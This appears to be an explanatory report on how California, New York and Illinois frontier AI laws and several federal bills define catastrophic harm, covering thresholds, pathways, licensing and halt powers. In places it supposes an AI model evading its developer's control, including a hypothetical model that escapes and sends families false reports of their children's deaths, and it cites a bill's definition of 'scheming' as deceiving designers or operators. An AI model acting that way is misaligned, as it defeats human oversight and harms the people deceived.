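# How frontier AI laws define the harms they protect against

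## The laws and the parts of a harm definition

Frontier AI laws place safety duties on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Three American states have passed one: California in 2025 with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York later that year with the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), and Illinois in 2026 with Senate Bill 315 (SB 315). Part of the European Union's AI Act covers much the same companies. The state laws let developers train and release models without a licence, but require them to look for the risk of a named set of harms, publish what they find and report certain events to the state. Most of these requirements therefore depend on how the laws define those harms.

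### The instruments

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He signed a later bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53.

New York lawmakers passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with wording of their own. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, and A&O Shearman noted reports that lawmakers had promised her they would make a number of changes in January. The amending bill repealed the text she had signed and replaced it with one that closely resembles SB 53. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*, which cites the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. In Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, despite what *Illinois Enacts AI Safety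 Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls strong opposition from the Trump administration to such state laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier*, published on 22 October 2026, lists all three state laws as enacted.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers' duties to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual independent audit start on 1 January 2028. The National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* gives the 2028 date for nearly every duty, including transparency reports and incident reports, which conflicts with the statute. Some of the reporting may still wait until 2028 in practice, because a large developer has to summarise risk assessments that it carries out under its framework.

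| Instrument | Term for the harm | Status in December 2026 | Main dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Critical harm | Never became law | Veto in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | In force | Signature 29 September 2025; effective 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical harm in the text of June 2025; catastrophic risk since the amendment | Enacted, not yet in force | Signature 19 December 2025; amendment 27 March 2026; effective 1 January 2027 |
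| Illinois SB 315 | Catastrophic risk | Enacted, not yet in force | Signature 6 July 2026; effective 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk (large-scale effects on health, safety, security, rights or society as a whole) | In force | In force since 1 August 2024; duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025 |

### Frontier models and their developers

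All three state laws start from the term "foundation model", which means an AI model that is trained on broad data, produces general output and can be adapted to many different tasks. The models behind chat assistants are examples. A foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's archive copy of the California statute, includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes in that count. A model initially trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is therefore below the threshold, but a further 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning would make it a frontier model.

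The thresholds use computing power as a proxy for capability. One advantage is that a developer can estimate it before training starts, and SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to favour such early, simple determinations when it reviews the thresholds each year. That review covers the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" but not "catastrophic risk", so the statute has a routine for updating whom it regulates but not which harms it covers.

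A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained a frontier model or begun to train one, so duties can apply before the model is finished. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. New York's original RAISE Act instead combined the 10^26 figure with a threshold of more than $100 million in computing costs for training, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The amendment adopted California's revenue test.

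Few companies meet these conditions. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* counts only a handful of models above 10^26 operations and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The EU's threshold is 10^25, a tenth of the American figure, so it covers more models. A developer cannot easily avoid the state laws by having its offices elsewhere. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* notes that SB 53 has no express territorial limit, while the RAISE Act applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. New York exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state.

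### Why the harms need a definition

Legislators have to choose a law's protected interests, meaning the things it exists to keep from harm: life, bodily integrity, property, public security, and the functioning of society. They have to choose because a general-purpose model can play a part in almost anything people do with information, from filing an incorrect tax return to making a nerve agent. If a statute only told developers to "assess the risks", they would have to guess which risks to test for, and an attorney general would have trouble showing that anyone had broken the rule.

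AI laws differ in the harms they address. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which the National Law Review contrasts with the frontier laws, attaches duties to systems that help decide who gets a job, a home, a loan, insurance or a place in education. It covers the treatment of individual consumers, regardless of the size of the model. In the findings that open SB 53, California's legislators wrote of danger from "malicious uses and malfunctions", and gave AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. All three reappear in the bill's definition of catastrophic risk.

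### SB 53's definition, part by part

California's definition, in section 22757.11(c) of its Business and Professions Code, has six parts. It covers the risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property losses, if the model behaved in one of three listed ways.

- Protected interests. There are two: life and limb, and property. Property may be tangible or intangible, but a separate section (22757.16) leaves out any fall in the value of equity, such as a drop in a company's share price.
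- Severity threshold. More than 50 people must die or suffer serious injury, or property damage and loss must exceed $1 billion. The harm must arise from one incident, so a developer cannot reach the figure by adding up unrelated cases.
- Risk qualifier. The risk must be "foreseeable and material". Because the definition concerns a risk, duties can arise before anyone has come to harm, but a far-fetched or trivial possibility does not trigger them.
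- Causal link. The developer's development, storage, use or deployment of the model must "materially contribute" to the harm. This is looser than sole cause: a terrorist's own part in an attack does not by itself rule out a material contribution from the developer. The word "storage" means that a model can pose a catastrophic risk while it sits unreleased on a company's servers.
- Pathways. The model must do one of three things. It may give "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It may carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or, equally unsupervised, do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it may evade the control of its developer or user.
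- Exclusions. The definition leaves out risks from information that anyone can find in much the same form in a source other than a foundation model. It also leaves out lawful activity of the federal government, and harm that the model caused in combination with other software without contributing materially to it.

A risk must meet all of the first five parts and fall outside the exclusions. Suppose a company's testers find that its new model can guide a small group through making a nerve agent and releasing it in a railway station, and they expect several hundred deaths. The risk is a threat to life, exceeds the threshold and involves a single incident. The testers have foreseen it, the model would contribute to it, and the weapons pathway applies. If the same instructions were publicly available in a manual in much the same form, the first exclusion would remove that information from the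 definition. If the model instead gave bad medical advice that killed 60 patients in separate cases over a year, the risk would not meet the definition, because the deaths would not result from a single incident and no pathway would apply.

The definition became narrower as the bill went through the legislature. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee records that amendments folded a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk" and added the exemptions for publicly available information, lawful federal activity and loss of equity value. The final act also includes a version of the definition in the Labor Code to protect whistleblowers. That version refers to foundation models in general, so an employee of a frontier developer who warns of catastrophic risk from one of its smaller models is also protected.

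New York and Illinois copied California's definition almost word for word. The phrase "loss of control" is open to many readings, but the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and California's statute both word this third pathway as "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Morrison Foerster likewise treats the two states' definitions as the same. New York also repeats California's rule on equity, as did the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, an earlier print of SB 315.

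Two summaries of the Illinois law contain errors. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) rightly calls its definition "virtually identical" to the other two, but lists fraud among the crimes in the second pathway. None of the three statutes lists fraud, though all of them count theft by false pretense as theft. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) makes a larger error, giving the property threshold as $1 million when the Illinois General Assembly's enacted text sets it at $1 billion. With the lower figure, a fairly ordinary ransomware attack could count as a catastrophe.

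### From the definition to the duties

The term "catastrophic risk" recurs in nearly every operative section of SB 53, and the duties build on one another.

A large frontier developer must first write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which sets out how it manages, assesses and mitigates catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the capability thresholds the developer uses to recognise a model that could pose such a risk, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, and how it reviews both before it releases the model or uses it extensively in-house. The definition of catastrophic risk already appears in company documents. On the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, OpenAI published a voluntary Frontier Governance Framework, which Mondaq describes as expressly designed to match the requirements of the three states.

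The developer then assesses each model under its framework. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model, with basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule.

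A developer may have to report a critical safety incident, a category that includes actual harm from a catastrophic risk. California's deadline is 15 days from discovery. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours once the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief that one has occurred. In all three states, the limit is 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

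None of these steps covers a risk outside the definition. For example, a model might be able to produce propaganda persuasive enough to swing an election. Unless the harm also occurs through one of the three pathways and reaches the threshold for victims or property, SB 53 does not require the developer to set a capability threshold for it in the framework or include a summary in the transparency report. A campaign that used the model this way would also not be a reportable materialisation of catastrophic risk. The developer may still test for the risk and publish the results.

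Developers can face civil penalties for failing to meet these duties. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation when a large frontier developer fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident, or does not follow its own framework. A statement made in good faith is not a violation if it was reasonable in the circumstances. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York's limits were $10 million and $30 million before its law was amended. Causing a catastrophe is not in itself a violation on California's or New York's list, although other laws may make the developer liable for it. Smaller frontier developers must also publish the basic transparency report and report incidents, but the civil penalty clauses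 in California and New York apply only to large developers.

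## Defining harms instead of licensing developers

The three state laws do not require developers to get permission before they train or release a frontier model. Some researchers, campaigners and members of Congress want a law that would, as existing laws do for banks and nuclear reactors. Such a law would still need to define harm, because officials would have to know which dangers justified a refusal. Some federal proposals of 2026 include a power to halt a model, which would need a definition of harm for the same reason.

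### What counts as a licence

A licensing law forbids an activity until an authority permits it. If a developer finishes a model and the authority does nothing, the developer has to wait. Under most other kinds of rule, it can go ahead, although it may have to publish documents first or face consequences later.

The clearest American example of developer licensing is a plan for a National AI Charter Act. The Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026) describes a federal charter that every AI company would need to do business in the United States. Congress would decide on charters for companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new authority would decide on the rest, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Companies would have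 to renew their charters every ten years and get separate federal approval before releasing high-risk systems.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026, would rely on registration, public reports, outside assessments and a power to suspend dangerous models, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Developers would not need a licence, although the organisations that assess the largest of them would.

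| Type of rule | If the authority does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | The developer may not go ahead | Jayapal's charter |
| Registration | The developer files its details and may go ahead | The FRONTIER Act's register of large developers |
| Disclosure duty | The developer publishes the required documents and may go ahead | SB 53's transparency reports |
| General safety duty | The developer may go ahead, but breaks the law if it has not taken the required care | The UK's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, applied to employers |
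| Liability after the event | The developer may go ahead, and pays if a court holds it responsible for harm | Ordinary negligence law |
| Power to halt | The developer may go ahead until it receives an order to stop | The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders |

An outright ban differs from all of these because no authority can lift it. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar plan a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. It also describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of advanced systems to maintain ways to suspend or shut them down, without which a developer could not obey an order to halt.

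### The case for licensing

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and colleagues (2023) made an early, detailed case for regulating frontier models before release. They argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once people are using it, and that its capabilities can spread quickly to others. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and enforcement that could include licences. ControlAI, a campaign group, has proposed a three-tier licensing scheme.

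Supporters of licensing point out that some harms cannot be undone. Court-ordered compensation cannot bring back people who die in an epidemic, and the company responsible may be unable to pay it. If a company causes $50 billion in losses and owns $10 billion in assets, other people bear most of the loss, and the threat of a lawsuit gives the company too little reason to take care. A developer also cannot recall a model after publishing its weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained model, because anyone may have copied them.

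Critics can accept all of this and still prefer a power to halt, which officials could also use before release without making every safe model wait. Delay can also lead to deaths, for example if a model would have helped researchers find a treatment sooner. The catastrophe also remains hypothetical. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) points out that the incidents leading laboratories disclosed had not caused widespread deaths or damage above $1 billion. Supporters of licensing can reply that a power to halt works only if officials learn of the danger in time, whereas a licence applicant has to bring them the evidence. A record without catastrophes is also weak evidence about the safety of models more capable than those already released.

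Another premise is that developers have reasons to judge their own models leniently. A company that delays a release loses revenue and may fall behind a rival, while outsiders would bear much of the harm from a bad decision. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after he vetoed SB 1047, warned of the example of tobacco companies, which knew about the dangers of smoking and kept evidence from the public. The report nevertheless mainly recommends transparency, outside assessment, whistleblower protection and the reporting of adverse events, rather than licensing.

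The main objection to requiring licences because developers are biased is that independent scrutiny can correct that bias without them. But assessors who hope for repeat business from the developer have a reason to be lenient, and even a critical assessment will not stop a release unless someone has the power to act on it. A developer's bias is therefore a good argument for outside assessment and some power to intervene, but it does not show that every model needs prior approval.

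Licensing also assumes that an authority can judge the danger better than the developer. Officials have some advantages because they can compare models from several companies and use classified intelligence about weapons and the groups that seek them. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* notes that the Department of Energy has deep expertise in supercomputing and national security research.

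An authority may still lack the staff. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the jobs the bill would give a new office in the Commerce Department, including licensing assessors, reviewing incident reports, revising the thresholds for coverage and advising on emergency orders. An office that also had to approve each model would need many more specialists, and AI companies want to hire the same people. Congress could pay for a larger office, but there would still be no agreed test for whether a model is safe. Until there is one, officials have little basis for overruling a developer in borderline cases, so the weakest premise in the case for licensing is that an authority can judge a model's safety.

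### The case for duties tied to defined harms

Supporters of defined duties first argue that a licence needs a test an applicant can pass or fail, and that there is no agreed test. If officials choose a poor one, they may approve dangerous models and turn away harmless ones. With a duty, lawmakers can instead name the outcome to avoid, such as an attack with mass casualties, and let developers change their methods as research improves. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, supported the FRONTIER Act partly because the Act does not fix a single testing method in law.

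A developer that chooses its own testing methods can choose ones its model will pass. Lawmakers can limit that freedom without writing the tests themselves. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), an Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and review them at least once a year. The statute would name the harm, and officials could update the rest by regulation.

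Permits can also slow down new companies and protect established ones. An established developer can live on revenue from its existing models while it waits for a decision, but a start-up may run out of money. The usual answer is that few start-ups train models above 10^26 operations, so a licence for frontier models alone would not affect most of them. This answer does not apply to Jayapal's plan, which covers every AI company. It also becomes less convincing as computing gets cheaper and more companies cross the threshold, unless officials raise the threshold.

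Established companies can influence legal duties as well as licences. In Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), the journalist Rebecca Kern describes how Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois legislation before it passed. Industry influence is a reason to be careful with any detailed regulation of AI. Licensing has the additional drawback that developers must wait for a decision.

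Another advantage of duties is that developers don't have to wait for officials to approve a licence. SB 53 already covers training and internal use, which a licence required only for release would not. A licence to train would cover both stages, but officials would have to judge a model before it existed.

Imposing duties without requiring permits has an obvious weakness, because it relies on the threat of punishment. California's maximum penalty for a violation is less than 0.2 per cent of a large frontier developer's annual revenue, which a company might treat as a cost of doing business. In response, supporters of duties can propose larger penalties or a power to halt a model, neither of which would make other developers wait for permission.

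### The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974

Britain has regulated workplaces through general duties for half a century. In 1972 a committee under Lord Robens reported that the country had too many detailed safety rules, and that they encouraged people to see safety as the job of outside inspectors. Parliament responded with the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Section 2 requires every employer to ensure, "so far as is reasonably practicable", its employees' health, safety and welfare at work. Section 3 requires every employer to protect other people from health and safety risks arising from its business.

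The Act names the interests it protects and lets employers decide how to protect them. A bakery needs no permission to switch on a new oven, but it commits an offence if the oven exposes its staff to a danger that it could reasonably have prevented. The offence does not require an injury. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of the trustees of London's Science Museum over cooling towers that might have spread the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease. The prosecution did not have to prove that anyone had inhaled the bacteria, because exposure to the risk was enough.

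Inspectors can also issue a prohibition notice to stop an activity if they believe it involves a risk of serious personal injury. British law requires permits only for a smaller group of hazards. The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 requires a site licence for a nuclear power station, and contractors need a licence for the more dangerous kinds of asbestos work.

Britain's 1974 Act requires employers to keep people safe so far as is reasonably practicable, which is more demanding than SB 53's requirement that large developers publish a framework and follow it. The British duty also has no severity threshold, so a risk to one worker is enough to trigger it.

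The nuclear example partly supports both sides of the licensing debate. It shows that a general duty can coexist with permits for activities whose failures would be exceptionally serious. But nuclear regulators can assess an application against established measures, such as radiation doses and the known ways a reactor can fail, while regulators of frontier AI have far fewer such measures.

### Why a licence needs a definition of harm

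Suppose Congress required a licence for every frontier model but did not specify the grounds for refusing one. An official might receive an application for a model that can write persuasive political messages, give passable legal advice and explain how to grow bacteria. Any of these abilities could harm someone. The applicant would have to guess what evidence to submit, as a developer would under an undefined duty to assess risks. The official could also reject the model for its political answers and call that a safety decision.

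Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* reports that Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, defended Jayapal's plan by comparing AI companies with banks, drug makers and nuclear operators. Those industries must meet public conditions before they can do business, but their regulators have relatively specific questions to answer. A drug regulator asks whether a medicine is safe and effective for a stated use, while a general-purpose model has no single stated use. Jayapal's plan would legally require companies to prevent "systemic risks and public harm", which leaves open most of the choice about which harms count. Broadband Breakfast adds that the plan does not define "AI company", so it is unclear who would need a charter.

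### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, confirmed on 16 October 2026 that it was circulating a draft federal bill among lawmakers. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model's release or use only with a judge's approval and only if there were an imminent risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model that evades its developer's controls.

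The process would usually begin with an outside evaluator registered with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay these evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to report it to the department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal district judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. No other federal department, agency or officer could suspend it.

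Anthropic's draft, as reported, uses the same figures as California's SB 53 but lists fewer pathways. SB 53's definition covers the earlier example of a model that helps a small group release a nerve agent. Under the draft, a judge could not suspend the model on that ground, because the list does not include chemical weapons. The judge could suspend it if the group planned to use a virus and the risk was imminent.

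Imminence is difficult to apply to an unreleased model. An evaluator might find that the model can help a beginner make a dangerous virus, without knowing of anyone who plans to make one. If "imminent" means that the deaths must be close, the judge would have to wait until someone had access to the model and had started making the virus. By then the developer might have published the weights, and a court order could not recall the copies. If "imminent" means that the danger must already exist, the judge could act before the release.

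The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that US export controls cut off access to two Anthropic models from 12 June to 1 July 2026. Export controls do not depend on a threshold of 50 casualties. The draft could take away a power the government now has, if its bar on other agencies extends to suspensions for reasons other than catastrophic risk.

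The draft would also override state and local rules on public risk disclosure, third-party audits and critical incident reporting, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. This override, known as preemption, could change which harms developers must consider. If the draft's disclosure duties used the same short list of pathways, California could no longer require developers to report on chemical weapons.

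Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law", so its position depends on whether its own draft is strong enough. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The two differ in who can halt a model, which supports his comparison.

### The FRONTIER Act

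The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce halt a model without first going to a judge. Its definition of catastrophic risk follows SB 53, with the same figures and much the same exclusions, but adds cyber weapons to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. It also covers any assistance with these weapons that is not publicly available, whereas SB 53 requires the assistance to be expert-level. The definition would cover the nerve agent example.

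The Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". This definition is broad because a catastrophic risk is itself a foreseeable and material risk of future harm. On a literal reading, a model that could help with an attack next year may already pose a present risk. A court might give "imminent" more weight, but the text could allow an order before anyone has planned an attack.

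An order would work as follows:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close to allow it.
2. The developer has 10 days to apply for a hearing. The Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
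3. The provisional order lasts no more than 45 days. To continue the suspension, the Secretary has to issue a final order with written findings while the provisional one is still in force.
4. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at that time.

Under the FRONTIER Act, no court could review a provisional order before the final one, except on a constitutional claim. A developer might therefore wait more than a month to bring an ordinary court challenge, whereas Anthropic's draft would involve a judge from the start. The Act would allow faster action in an emergency but give a mistaken or politically motivated official more freedom to act. Anyone who violated an order that bound them would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, with each day counted separately, and a wilful violation could bring up to ten years in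 prison.

The bill would make this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. It would not limit restrictions, such as export controls, that are imposed for other reasons.

The definition of catastrophic risk also governs the bill's one real licensing scheme. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation. To grant the licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the organisation was independent of the AI industry and that its plan was adequate to keep catastrophic risk, as the bill defines it, at an acceptable level.

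*Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum analysis of the bill, points out that a developer would have to report a loss of control even if nobody was hurt, but the Secretary could issue an emergency order only for an imminent risk of catastrophe. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps in their safeguards earlier. On 19 November, Trahan outlined revisions that would let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards.

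The same revisions would change the bill's effect on state law. As introduced, it bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of this clause. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the new outline would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one. A state could then presumably keep a lower severity threshold or a longer list of pathways, depending on the final wording.

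### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) in September 2025. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and, on request, hand over materials such as code, training data and model weights. Nobody could deploy such a model without meeting both conditions. The bill stops short of pre-market approval, although Biometric Update describes its mechanism that way. The penalty for a violation would be at least $1 million a day.

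Under the bill, a developer that had joined the programme and handed over its materials could deploy a model even if it did badly in the department's tests. The department could delay a release in practice by asking for more material, but the bill does not let it refuse permission because a model is dangerous. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) calls the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme", which describes the text more accurately than "approval". The bill could also lead to actual licensing, since the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress recommendations on licensing requirements within 360 days.

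The programme would measure the likelihood of an "adverse AI incident". This term covers loss of control, the risk that an adversary turns a system into a weapon, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming", which means deceiving the people who design or operate the system. It also covers significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. The definition sets no minimum number of victims or amount of damage. Loss of control includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions, so a chatbot that exceeds its operator's word limit would qualify under a literal reading.

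Such a wide definition causes limited problems in a research programme, because officials can choose to test for the serious cases. It would work badly as a ground for refusing a licence, since nearly every model fails to follow an instruction at some point. If Congress later turned the programme into a licensing system, it would have to add a severity threshold or some other limit.

| | Anthropic's draft, as reported | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Hawley-Blumenthal bill |
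|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | The same figures | Any "adverse AI incident", with no minimum severity |
| Pathways | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of control | Five kinds of weapon, unsupervised cyberattacks or serious crimes, evasion of control | A broad list, including scheming and harm to labour markets |
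| What stops a model | A judge's order at the Commerce Department's request | An order from the Secretary of Commerce | The developer's failure to join the programme or hand over materials |
| Effect on state laws | Overrides some of them | Overrides some of them; the November outline would keep stronger ones | No preemption clause |

### After the November elections

None of the three proposals had become law by early December 2026, and Anthropic's text remained a private draft. The FRONTIER Act was referred to two House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Obernolte told Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that he hoped for a hearing in November, but by the end of that month Trahan's revisions were under way and the full new text was not yet public. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced,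 and Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists that referral as the latest action. A draft bill from the Office of Sen. Blackburn would also require developers to take part in an evaluation programme.

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November. Kern expects they could push for stronger safeguards instead of accepting the old Congress's compromises. Preemption remains in dispute. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, covers a panel where Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued for one national standard, while Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027,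 so sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

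## Injury to people and damage to property

The three state laws and the federal FRONTIER Act share a severity threshold of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or property losses above $1 billion. A court can count casualties and money, but it first has to know which injuries qualify and which losses are losses of property, and SB 53 leaves much of that open.

### Serious injury, bodily injury and psychological injury

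SB 53 uses three phrases for harm short of death. The definition of catastrophic risk refers to "serious injury", the list of critical safety incidents to "bodily injury", and the 24-hour reporting rule to "serious physical injury". AGORA's copy of the statute does not define any of them. The New York State Senate's amending bill, *S. 8828*, repeats all three phrases and does not define them either.

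A California court would probably look at how other state laws define similar terms. Section 243 of the Penal Code, which deals with battery, defines "serious bodily injury" as a serious impairment of physical condition. Its examples include loss of consciousness, concussion, a broken bone, a wound that needs extensive stitching, and serious disfigurement. Section 6302 of the Labor Code, which deals with workplace safety, sets a higher threshold. It defines a "serious injury or illness" as one that requires a hospital stay for more than observation or tests, or that involves an amputation, the loss of an eye, or serious permanent disfigurement.

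The choice between the two tests can decide a case. Suppose a toxic gas kills 10 people, puts 30 in hospital for several days and makes another 15 faint. Those 15 recover in the emergency department and go home the same evening. Under the Penal Code's test there are 55 casualties, which is above the threshold, but under the Labor Code's test there are only 40, which is below it.

One argument for the criminal-law test is that SB 53 already borrows from criminal law, since its second pathway refers to murder, assault, extortion and theft. The workplace test, however, has a purpose closer to SB 53's, because employers use it to decide which accidents to report to the state. Section 5 of the act requires courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, which probably favours the wider, criminal-law test. Until a court rules, a developer that uses the wider test is less likely to leave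 something out.

"Injury" also has to include illness, although SB 53 does not mention it. Otherwise, people who fell ill in an epidemic caused by a biological weapon would not count as injured, and much of the weapons pathway would have no effect.

The incident definitions that use the term "bodily injury" do not qualify it with "serious" or set a minimum number of victims. One person's broken wrist would meet these definitions if it resulted from a loss of control of the model.

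Whether "serious injury" includes psychological injury is harder to determine. A model might escape its developer's control and send thousands of families convincing false reports that their children have died, leaving two hundred parents with severe post-traumatic stress but no physical harm. The attorney general could point out that the legislature wrote "bodily" and "physical" elsewhere in the act but left both words out of the definition of catastrophic risk. A developer could answer that "serious injury" appears next to "death", which suggests physical harm of a similar kind, and that California's legislators name mental harm when they want to include it. Section 3208.3 of the Labor Code, for example, has separate rules on compensation for psychiatric injury.

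The developer's side of this argument is slightly stronger, and its case on "bodily injury" is stronger still. In *Chatton v. National Union* (1992), an insurance dispute, the California Court of Appeal held that the phrase meant physical injury and did not cover emotional distress alone.

Deaths and serious injuries count towards the same total, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would make 51 casualties. Summaries sometimes leave out the injuries, which makes the law look narrower than it is. The synopsis in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, gives the threshold as "more than 50 deaths". Casualties and property losses are not added together, so an incident with 45 casualties and $950 million in damage meets neither threshold and is outside the definition.

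### How the thresholds changed

| Text | People | Property |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, June 2024 version | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million, except for weapons |
| New York RAISE Act, as introduced and as passed in June 2025 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion |
| California SB 53, July 2025 draft | More than 100 | More than $1 billion |
| California SB 53, as enacted | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
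| New York RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |

According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon had to cause "mass casualties" to qualify under SB 1047, which set no specific number of victims. A cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or a serious or violent felony that a model committed autonomously, could instead qualify by causing at least $500 million in damage. A final clause covered other grave harms of comparable severity.

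The bill did not define "mass casualties", and the phrase has no settled meaning. A federal statute on help for local police sets the threshold for a "mass killing" at three deaths. Emergency planners call an event a mass casualty incident when it injures more people than local services can treat, so a bus crash might qualify in a rural county but not in Los Angeles. A developer could not have been confident about whether the bill covered a risk to 30 people.

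The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 53* (2025), quotes the governor's objection in his veto message that SB 1047 did not rest on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. The vagueness of "mass casualties" was not his stated reason for the veto, but SB 53 replaced the term with a number and doubled SB 1047's dollar figure. The higher figure fits the committee's description of SB 53 as narrower than its predecessor.

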